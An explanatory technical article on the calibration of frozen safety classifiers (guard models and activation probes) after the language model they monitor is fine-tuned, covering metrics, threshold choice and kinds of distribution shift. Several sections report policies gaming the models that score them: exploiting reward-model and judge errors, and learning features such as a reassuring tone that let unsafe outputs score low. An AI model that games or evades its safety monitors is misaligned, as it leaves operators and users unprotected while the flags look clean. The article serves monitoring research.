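# Calibration of frozen safety classifiers after the language model they monitor is fine-tuned

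## What is a frozen safety classifier, and when is it calibrated?

A safety classifier is a program that scores text entering or leaving a language model for harmful content, so that the operator can block or review it. Google runs such classifiers in user-facing versions of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and Meta publishes the weights of its own classifier, Llama Guard.

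An operator tunes the classifier, and picks the score at which the system intervenes, for one version of the language model. The developer then trains the model further or releases a successor, and the classifier often stays unchanged. Whether its scores still mean the same thing is a question of calibration, a word researchers in this field use for two different properties.

### The policy, the classifier and the threshold

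The *policy* is the monitored language model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means anything that turns a situation into a distribution over actions. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. *Adaptation* is any later training of the policy. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged), preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning against a reward.

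*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines two classification tasks. The policy f receives a user's prompt X and returns a response R = f(X). In prompt classification, the classifier g estimates the probability of a label Y from the prompt alone, p(Y | X). In response classification, it estimates that probability from the prompt and response together, p(Y | X, R).

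The system flags an exchange when the estimate is at or above a threshold T. The operator may then refuse the request, cut off the response, or pass the exchange to a slower and better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to one that uses much more. A false alarm at the first stage therefore takes some computing time but does not cause a refusal.

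A *frozen* safety classifier is one whose weights and threshold stay fixed while the policy goes through adaptation.

### Guard models and probes

A *guard model* is a frozen safety classifier that is itself a separate language model and reads the exchange as text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard by training Llama2-7b, a general language model with seven billion parameters, on three quarters of a labelled collection of 13,997 prompts and responses. Its input contains a list of harm categories with guidelines, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's turns or the agent's. An operator can change what Llama Guard classifies as harmful by editing the guidelines, without any training, so freezing a guard model has to include freezing its instructions.

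A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the policy's activations as input instead of text. Activations, or hidden states, are the vectors of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the policy processes a prompt. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w holds one learned weight for each entry of h, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, average one layer's hidden states over the tokens of a prompt, rescale each entry by its mean and standard deviation on the training prompts, and fit a logistic regression to 3,200 labelled prompts. They then freeze the weights, the threshold, the rescaling statistics and the choice of layer.

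Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the policy computes its activations anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the computation for separate guards of various sizes at between 0.6% and 25% of the policy's own, compared with 0.1% for a probe. They describe the probe figure as illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

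Adaptation affects the two kinds of classifier differently. A guard is a fixed function of text, so it gives the same exchange the same score before and after adaptation. Only the exchanges change, because the adapted policy writes different responses. A guard that judges prompts alone is unaffected unless users start to ask for different things. A probe scores the policy's activations, which adaptation changes even for the same prompt, so its score can change when the text does not. A probe on responses is also affected by the new text. Shire and Kim isolate the effect of the activations by keeping the prompts fixed and replacing the underlying model.

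Fine-tuning can greatly change a policy's output even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects earlier results in which innocuous training data weakened a policy's own safeguards. In one, the policy was Llama-2-7b-chat, fine-tuned on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In another, training examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. A classifier monitoring such a policy would receive compliant answers to requests that the policy used to refuse.

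### Why developers leave the classifier alone

Most papers assume the classifier is frozen without arguing that it should be. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues) describes guard models as a "static protection layer" that people expect to keep working whatever changes around it. Shire and Kim list the frozen probe among their study's assumptions, and in their scenario someone other than the operator decides when the policy model is updated. So a classifier may well stay frozen without anyone having decided to freeze it.

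One reason to keep a classifier frozen is the cost of retraining it. Fitting a logistic regression probe to a few thousand prompts is quick, but labeling and testing are expensive for either kind of classifier. Inan and colleagues had an in-house team of experts label their prompts and responses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put their system through more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks by human testers, and those results would not cover a retrained classifier.

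The same fact makes freezing somewhat useful for audits, because a reviewer who has examined one set of weights and one threshold can check that they are still in use. This is more an inference than a documented motive for freezing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues come closest to stating it when they reject training the policy itself to classify. They expect side effects on the policy's performance and less freedom to patch it, and they prefer designs that isolate the classifier from the production model.

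Retraining a classifier also shifts its scores, so the old threshold may no longer fit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier account of Anthropic's system, reports new thresholds after improvements to the classifiers. Shire and Kim cite a similar practice in computer security, where Berlin refits the relation between score and false-alarm rate at every release of a malware-style detector because retraining shifts its scores. An operator who never retrains the classifier avoids these shifts, but not those caused by changes in the policy.

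Finally, fine-tuning can severely damage a guard, even when the training data is harmless. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guards for three epochs on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset with no harmful content. No policy was involved in the experiment. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of a set of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards. All of its outputs after training counted as "ambiguous", meaning they neither refused nor complied. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%.

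These figures need some care because the set held only 20 prompts and the scoring looked for refusal keywords, which suits a chatbot better than a model that writes labels. For example, 90% of Llama Guard 3's outputs were already ambiguous before any training, and its refusal rate then rose from 5% to 15%. Alpaca also has little to do with moderation, so retraining a guard on freshly labelled outputs of the new policy would presumably be less risky. The result is good evidence against casually fine-tuning guards, but weaker evidence for never updating them.

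### From two logits to a probability

A guard model writes words, and calibration needs numbers. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one over the whole vocabulary. In Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so Inan and colleagues can read the classifier's score off the first token it produces. Liu and colleagues drop all other tokens and renormalise over the two that matter:

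p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z stands for a token's logit. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_unsafe) shows that only the difference between the logits counts, since p(unsafe) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe). With logits of 4 and 2 the unsafe probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. Equal logits give 0.5. An operator who simply accepts the likelier of the two words as the verdict has thus chosen a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without noticing.

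The renormalisation is a convention, and some researchers use another. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guards for a local language setting, keeps the full softmax. If the guard wrote "unsafe" with probability p, the unsafe probability is p. If it wrote "safe" with probability p, the unsafe probability is 1 − p. Suppose the softmax gives 0.60 to "safe", 0.30 to "unsafe" and 0.10 to everything else. The unsafe probability is 0.33 after renormalisation but 0.40 by the *TWGuard* rule, which counts the remaining 0.10 as unsafe. The two rules give nearly the same value when the label tokens hold nearly all the probability, but a study that switched rules between its first and second measurements could report a change even though the guard's output was identical.

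The guard in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each explain the text, then takes the sigmoid of the difference as the probability that the text is unsafe. This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. In production, the share of items that are unsafe, called the *prevalence*, is usually far from one half; Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic.

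### Probability calibration

Nothing so far guarantees that a score of 0.88 deserves the name of probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the requirement by example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence in the prediction. For a safety classifier it is more natural to speak of the unsafe class. *Probability calibration* then means that among outputs with an unsafe probability of p, a share p is in fact unsafe. The two versions are closely related. At a threshold of 0.5, an output with an unsafe probability of 0.05 gets the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.95.

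Measuring calibration requires a person or a stronger model to supply *reference labels*, the verdicts that the study treats as the truth. Errors in those labels affect every calibration statistic.

No finite sample contains enough outputs with a confidence of exactly 0.83 to check the definition at that value, so researchers group outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few outputs.

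The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of outputs, Bₘ the set of outputs in bin m, acc their accuracy and conf their mean confidence. Take 100 outputs that fall into two bins:

| Outputs in bin | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
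|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Both bins are overconfident. If the smaller bin were underconfident instead, with 28 correct and an accuracy of 0.70, the ECE would still be 0.08 because the formula takes absolute values. The ECE can therefore stay the same when the direction of miscalibration changes. It has other faults too, such as depending on how the bins are drawn. Liu and colleagues found an average ECE above 0.10 for even the best of nine guards.

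The *Brier score*, which doesn't require bins, is the mean of (p̂ − y)², where p̂ is the predicted probability that an output is unsafe and y is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. A prediction of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 if the output is unsafe and 0.81 if it is safe. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best score on average. *HypeLoRA* (2026), a paper on calibrated fine-tuning, points out that the Brier score measures both calibration and sharpness, the tendency to give predictions far from the average.

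Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe and a classifier gives every output an unsafe probability of 0.10. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless because it can't tell safe outputs from unsafe ones. Its Brier score is 0.09, while a classifier that is always certain and always right scores zero. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the classifier separates safe from unsafe outputs, so if it gets worse after an adaptation, the cause may be lost calibration or new outputs that are harder to tell apart.

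### Ranking and the operating point

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a classifier separates unsafe outputs from safe ones. It is the chance that a random unsafe output scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ordering gets 1, and a classifier that gives every output the same score gets 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on order, halving every score doesn't change it, even if the scores were accurate probabilities before and no longer are. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that ordinary AUROC is unreliable at the very low false-alarm rates that production requires, so they compute a version on a logarithmic scale of false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

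Users of a deployed system experience its *operating point*, the pair of error rates at the fixed threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, pairs it with the false-negative rate, the share of unsafe items that the classifier passes as safe. The true-positive rate is one minus the false-negative rate.

Developers choose the threshold T in several ways. Shire and Kim set T to the lowest score that at most 1% of their benign calibration prompts reach. With 1,000 such prompts, T is near the tenth-highest score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues aim for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. That rate includes correct flags, so it approximates the false-positive rate only to the extent that harmful conversations are rare there. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted combination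 of false positives and false negatives on validation data, with the most weight on false positives.

A threshold from a finite sample is uncertain even if nothing changes later. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound for a threshold set at a quantile of m independent safe scores. If the target false-positive rate is q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no higher than

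q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 safe examples and δ = 5%, the guaranteed ceiling is 5.3%. Lowering it to 1.5% takes roughly 74,000 examples. This is a worst case, and the typical sampling error with 1,000 examples is nearer 0.3 percentage points. More importantly here, the bound does not limit the rate of missed unsafe outputs, and it assumes that new safe outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which may no longer hold after the model is adapted.

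The *source distribution* is the data used to calibrate the classifier, and the *target distribution* is the data the adapted policy produces. *Calibration transfer* is the degree to which calibration measured on the source still holds on the target.

### Two properties under one name

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use "calibrated classifier thresholds" to mean that a threshold meets its target rate. Liu and colleagues use calibration to mean that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Shire and Kim use the word for the operating point and state that they do not mean expected calibration error (ECE).

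Either property can fail while the other holds. Suppose the threshold is 0.97 and 10 of 1,000 safe outputs score at or above it. The false-positive rate is exactly 1%, as intended. But if 10 unsafe outputs also score that high, only half of the flagged outputs are unsafe, whereas at least 97% would be if the scores were calibrated.

For the opposite case, take a classifier that gives only two scores, 0.01 and 0.50, and flags everything at 0.50. Its probabilities are correct both before and after an adaptation, but the adapted policy produces more borderline outputs:

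| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored 0.01 (unsafe among them) | 9,800 (98) | 9,000 (90) |
| Outputs scored 0.50 (unsafe among them) | 200 (100) | 1,000 (500) |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| True-positive rate | 51% | 85% |

In both columns, 1% of the low group and half of the high group are unsafe, so probability calibration is perfect in both. But the false-positive rate has risen fivefold, so an operator who promised users a rate of 1% is no longer meeting it.

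Good ranking guarantees neither calibrated probabilities nor a stable operating point. Lek and colleagues note that a guard can rank unsafe examples well around its threshold and still assign poor probabilities. Shire and Kim found that the operating point can shift with little change in ranking. They made 18 comparisons that changed the policy and held the prompts and labels fixed. In the worst one, a probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. They did not measure probability calibration, so their result does not show whether ECE changed.

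To block outputs, an operator needs only a threshold with predictable error rates. Estimating how much harmful material a policy produces requires calibrated probabilities, because their average equals the fraction of outputs that are unsafe. In the table, the scores before the adaptation add up to 198, the number of unsafe outputs.

A measured change in either property can have two kinds of cause. *Real drift* occurs when the adaptation changes how the classifier's scores relate to the true share of unsafe items or to the classifier's error rates. An *evaluation artefact* is a change in measured calibration that comes from the sample, the statistic, the labels or the test set-up. For example, switching from the two-token rule to the full softmax between measurements would produce an artefact even if the guard, the policy and the outputs stayed the same.

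## Why can calibration change when the classifier does not?

A classifier's calibration depends on the outputs it scores, which come from the language model it monitors. After that model is fine-tuned, the outputs that receive a given score may be unsafe more or less often than before.

A classifier with score S and reference label Y, where Y = 1 means unsafe, is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s. Fine-tuning the monitored language model can break this equation in four ways, which rest on different assumptions and change different statistics.

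### Unsafe outputs become rarer or more common

In the simplest case, the adaptation changes only the prevalence of unsafe outputs. Safety training might make unsafe outputs rarer without changing the distribution of scores among either the unsafe outputs or the safe ones. Statisticians call this *label shift*. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) illustrates it with a disease that causes the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in some populations than in others.

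The effect on the score follows from Bayes' rule. Let ρ be the old prevalence and ρ′ the new one. Among outputs with score s, the odds of being unsafe are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × [ρ / (1 − ρ)].

By assumption the first bracket is the same before and after. Only the second changes, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by [ρ′ / (1 − ρ′)] / [ρ / (1 − ρ)]. Taking logarithms, and writing logit p for ln(p / (1 − p)), gives

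logit p′ = logit p + logit ρ′ − logit ρ.

Here p is the calibrated score and p′ the true unsafe probability after the shift. For an invented example, take a score of 0.8 from a classifier calibrated at 50% prevalence, and let the prevalence fall to 10%. The odds go from 4 to 4/9, so the true probability is about 0.31. The same result in counts:

| Invented example | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
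|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs (40% of them score 0.8) | 500 (200) | 100 (40) |
| Safe outputs (10% of them score 0.8) | 500 (50) | 900 (90) |
| Unsafe share among outputs scored 0.8 | 200/250 = 80% | 40/130 = 31% |

If the threshold is 0.8 and nothing scores higher, the false-positive rate is 10% and the true-positive rate is 40% in both columns. AUROC is also unchanged, because neither group's scores have changed. The scores are wrong only as probabilities, and the errors are largest away from the ends of the scale. After the same shift, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 0.92, and a score of exactly zero still corresponds to a probability of zero.

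Better training would not prevent this. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier for the source data needs the correction on the target data. The formula also assumes that the scores are already calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that many classifiers are overconfident and need calibrating before being adjusted for prevalence.

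*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) shows the effect in real data, though probably not in isolation. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a judge on 1,024 mathematics answers from four language models, of which 36% were correct. They then froze the judge and used its estimated probability of correctness as the reward for training another model, Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B was better at mathematics than the calibration data would suggest (it solved 72% of a standard test before any training), and the judge's scores on its answers were on average 0.04 to 0.06 too low. In a second run, they kept only problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed. Only 17% of the answers were then correct, but the judge's mean score was 0.28, so its scores were too high on average.

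As the formula predicts, the judge's estimates were too low where correct answers were more common than in the calibration data and too high where they were rarer. But its AUROC fell from 0.956 in the first run to 0.89 in the second, which a change in prevalence alone cannot cause. The wrong answers to the hard problems were presumably also harder to recognise, so the kind of output changed as well as its frequency.

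### The mix of responses changes

Outputs with the same score are usually of different kinds. Suppose half the outputs scored 0.8 are terse and half are verbose, and that 90% of the terse ones are unsafe but only 70% of the verbose ones. Overall, 80% are unsafe, so the classifier is calibrated at that score. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to give longer explanations, and nine in ten of the outputs with this score are now verbose. The unsafe share within each kind has not changed, but the overall share falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72.

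In general, with g standing for the kind of output,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ_g P(g | S = s) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, g).

Fine-tuning the language model changes the distribution of the classifier's inputs but not the probability of the label for any given input. This is called *covariate shift*. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes a shift in the prompts from a shift in the responses, in which a different or updated model answers the same prompts. Fine-tuning mainly causes a shift in the responses.

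If a classifier's score equaled the true probability that each exchange x is unsafe, s(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), it would stay calibrated however fine-tuning changed the mix of outputs. Every output scored 0.8 would have an unsafe probability of 0.8, so any mixture of them would also average 0.8. Calibration is a much weaker property, since it only requires the errors among outputs with the same score to cancel on the source data. A low ECE on the old policy's outputs therefore does not distinguish a classifier that is right about each kind of output from one that is wrong about several kinds in opposite directions.

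Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge has errors of this sort. Before calibration, answers it scored above 0.9 were correct 94% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 74% of the time on programming problems. Prevalence cannot explain the gap, because correct answers were more common in programming (60% against 48%), which by the formula should have made a high score more reliable there. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that judges code without running it cannot detect the edge case on which the code fails. Whatever the reason, if a policy's traffic moved from general knowledge to code, the same score would be a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

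A change of policy does not always break calibration. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated a judge of answer quality on one policy and checked it on four others answering the same prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the reference labels. The calibration held for a clone of the first policy, a "premium" policy, and one with a different system prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, where the calibrated scores overestimated answer quality by 0.31 on average. Their method can take response length into account, because judges tend to favour long answers. Their check compares averages over all of a policy's answers, so it would miss an overestimate at high scores that cancelled an underestimate at low ones. The results are weak evidence that calibration survives ordinary differences between models, and the study did not test safety labels.

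Prevalence and mix probably changed together in an older study of toxic language. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared human ratings with scores from the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier whose makers intend its scores as probabilities. The study changed the language model's outputs by training new models on filtered text, steering generation or discarding toxic samples, but left the classifier unchanged. With the standard model, people were more likely to rate text as toxic when its score was higher. After the strongest interventions, most outputs that scored above 0.75 were false positives.

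Rarer toxicity would have that effect by itself, and the human raters did find the detoxified models less toxic. But harmless mentions of identity groups were disproportionately common among the false positives, and 30% of one heavily filtered model's outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The outputs that still scored high seem to have been largely the kind of text that the classifier had always misjudged. The raters judged only 300 samples per model, and the researchers deliberately over-sampled high scores, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

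### The label comes to mean something else

Some classifiers estimate a fact about the policy, not about a finished text. An operator may want to know, before generation starts, whether a prompt will lead to an unsafe response. The right answer is then

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_r f(r | x) × h(x, r),

where x is the prompt, f(r | x) is the policy's probability of giving response r, and h(x, r) is 1 if that exchange is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Adaptation changes f, so it changes the correct answer for the very same prompt. This is *concept shift*: the probability of the label given the input is no longer what it was. Being right about every input before the adaptation gives no protection here. ProbGuard, a guard that predicts from the first few tokens whether the rest will be unsafe, has a target of this kind, since Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define it by what the monitored model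 would go on to write.

Take an invented set of 10,000 prompts. The classifier gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.30, because the policy complies with 30% of such requests, and gives the rest 0.01. Fine-tuning on harmless data then weakens the policy's refusals, and it complies with 60% of the first group. With a threshold of 0.30:

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scored 0.30 that lead to unsafe responses | 300 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
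| Prompts scored 0.01 that lead to unsafe responses | 90 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.03 |
| False-positive rate | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The prompts' scores have not changed. The false-positive rate has fallen and AUROC has risen because more of the flagged prompts are now correctly flagged, but the classifier underestimates the risk of those prompts by half. If the policy had started to comply with the 9,000 low-scored prompts instead, AUROC would have fallen.

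A guard that reads the completed response largely avoids this problem, because whether a text contains bomb-making instructions does not depend on who wrote it. The same is true of a prompt classifier whose label means "this request is harmful" rather than "this model will comply". The operator therefore needs to know what the training labels meant, and product names such as "prompt guard" may not make this clear.

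### The policy is trained against the classifier

Unlike in the cases so far, fine-tuning depends on the classifier's mistakes when a developer uses the classifier to reward the language model for low unsafe scores or to choose the fine-tuning data. Training then suppresses the unsafe outputs that the classifier detects. Unsafe outputs that it scores too low receive the same reward as safe ones, and the language model may learn to produce more of them.

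In a hypothetical example, the classifier gives low scores to 1,000 outputs before the language model is fine-tuned, and 50 of them (5%) are unsafe. Fine-tuning changes 200 outputs that the classifier used to flag so that they now get low scores, and 100 of the changed outputs are unsafe. Now 150 of the 1,200 low-scored outputs (12.5%) are unsafe.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
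| Low-scored outputs (unsafe among them) | 1,000 (50) | 1,200 (150) |
| Flagged outputs (unsafe among them) | 250 (200) | 50 (40) |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 21% |

An operator who watched only the classifier would see flags fall by 80%, but unsafe outputs fell by only 24%, from 250 to 190. The false-positive rate also fell, which should reduce complaints about needless refusals.

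This is formally covariate shift again, because each text keeps its label. But here the new mix of texts is correlated with the classifier's errors, so there is little reason to expect the errors to cancel.

Selecting on the score alone does not break calibration. Suppose a developer samples many responses to one prompt and keeps those with the lowest scores. Among the kept responses with a score of 0.05, the unsafe share is the same as among all sampled responses with that score, because the selection used no other information. Calibration breaks when the policy learns a feature that lowers the score, such as a reassuring tone, and applies it to unsafe content. It can also break when training moves the policy's outputs into a range of extreme scores that were rare in the calibration data. Errors in that range add almost nothing to the expected calibration error until the outputs move there.

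### What reward-model research has found

Researchers worked out most of this on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know how far one can optimise against such a model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human (the "gold" reward) and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised policies against the frozen proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept going up. For reinforcement learning the curve

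R(d) = d(α − β log d)

fitted the gold reward well. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, a measure of how far the distribution over responses has moved, and α and β are fitted constants. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. The size of the policy made little difference, but they tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues separate several causes. The mildest is noise. If the proxy score X̂ is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then

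E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If true quality and noise have equal variances and means of zero, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true quality of 1. A calibrated score already includes this discount, because calibration means that the score equals the expected true quality of responses with that score. This noise also cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls, because under this model expected quality always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame what they call extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves outside the proxy's training data, where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. This case is more worrying for a frozen safety classifier. Gao and colleagues also describe a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy, but they considered their models too weak to do this.

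Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. The useful K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, roughly doubling as M goes from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments. They tested the law by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so it is not yet known whether it holds when the policy itself is trained.

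In several recent cases, a policy has exploited a specific error in the model that scores it. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy produced apologies until training collapsed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which policies raised a judge's pass rate on school mathematics with no gain in accuracy, and the errors also fooled judges from other model families.

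But a policy does not always exploit a frozen classifier. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's study, the gap between the frozen judge's scores and the truth hardly changed over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, and the ECE over the whole run was 0.074. They say nobody had previously measured a reward's calibration on the policy's changing outputs during reinforcement learning. The judge was about fifteen times larger than the policy, the run was short, and the company that built the judge did the study, so I would not expect every frozen classifier to do as well.

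*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a frozen critic ranked correct answers above wrong ones equally well throughout 310 steps. Policies rewarded with its continuous score still got worse late in training as they exploited its remaining length bias. A stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not found a classifier's errors.

The judge's quality clearly affects how much a policy exploits it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that did not reason before scoring exploited them severely, while policies trained with reasoning judges also scored higher with a stronger reference judge. Since that reference judge is also a language model, the policies may partly have learned to produce outputs that both judges score highly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* finds that policies exploit weaker judges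 faster within a model family. The starting policy also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that a reward model's errors are harmless on outputs the policy almost never produces, which implies that which errors are harmful can change as the policy changes.

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics or general helpfulness. The closest work on safety is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which studies training models to refuse harmful requests, using probabilistic safety judges as the reward. It reports that safety judges share a blind spot and argues for audits that do not depend on the judges. If that is right, a second guard model may be a poor check on the first after such training.

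### Reading AUROC, ECE and the false-positive rate together

The predictions below assume a fixed threshold and unchanged scores for unchanged text, so they apply to guard models but not always to probes.

| What the adaptation changed | AUROC | ECE | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Unchanged | Usually rises; scores too high if unsafe outputs became rarer | Unchanged |
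| Mix of responses | May rise or fall | Rises if the errors for different kinds of output no longer cancel | May rise or fall |
| Meaning of the label | May rise or fall | Usually rises, even if the classifier was right for every input | May change although no score has |
| Policy trained against the classifier | Tends to fall, but may hold | Rises, with low scores too low | Tends to fall, along with the true-positive rate |

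The first row, a change in prevalence alone, is the easiest to rule out. If AUROC or the false-positive rate has changed by more than sampling error, something besides prevalence changed. If neither has, one can put the new prevalence into the formula and see whether the corrected scores match the labels. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) takes this approach to loan defaults, treating prevalence as one of several possible causes and testing whether the observed miscalibration is consistent with it.

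The other rows overlap, and three numbers are not enough to tell them apart. When only the mix of outputs has changed, terse outputs with a score of 0.8 are unsafe as often as before, and so are verbose ones. The drift therefore disappears when each kind is compared separately, provided the outputs are divided into the right kinds. When the label has changed meaning, the drift appears on identical inputs, because the same prompts lead to unsafe responses at a different rate when responses are sampled again from the adapted policy. The effect of training against the classifier appears among unflagged outputs, so an evaluation that labels only flagged outputs will miss it.

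## Do classifiers that read the text stay calibrated on another policy's outputs?

Often they do not, but a limited search found no study of the most relevant case, which would compare one frozen guard model's ECE on a single policy's answers to the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. The closest study found, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), examines how supervised fine-tuning affects a model's confidence in its own answers, so it involves no frozen classifier. It also uses PRR instead of ECE. On reading-comprehension questions, PRR rose from 0.064 to 0.345 for one measure of confidence and fell from 0.094 to −0.238 for another.

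The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers have applied one frozen classifier to the outputs of several language models and found that its ECE can differ severalfold between two of them. One group followed two frozen judges, each through a training run that used its scores as the reward, and found that each judge's average error changed by no more than 0.04 over 100 steps.

### Nine guards on public datasets

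Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. All nine can classify responses, and six can also classify prompts. Seven datasets test prompt classification and four test response classification. The twelfth contains jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the responses to them. The first two columns below are averages over datasets, and the last two come from the jailbreak set alone.

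| ECE | Prompts | Responses | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 0.280 | – | 0.271 |
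| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 0.178 | – | 0.198 |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 | – | 0.129 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 | 0.349 | 0.131 |

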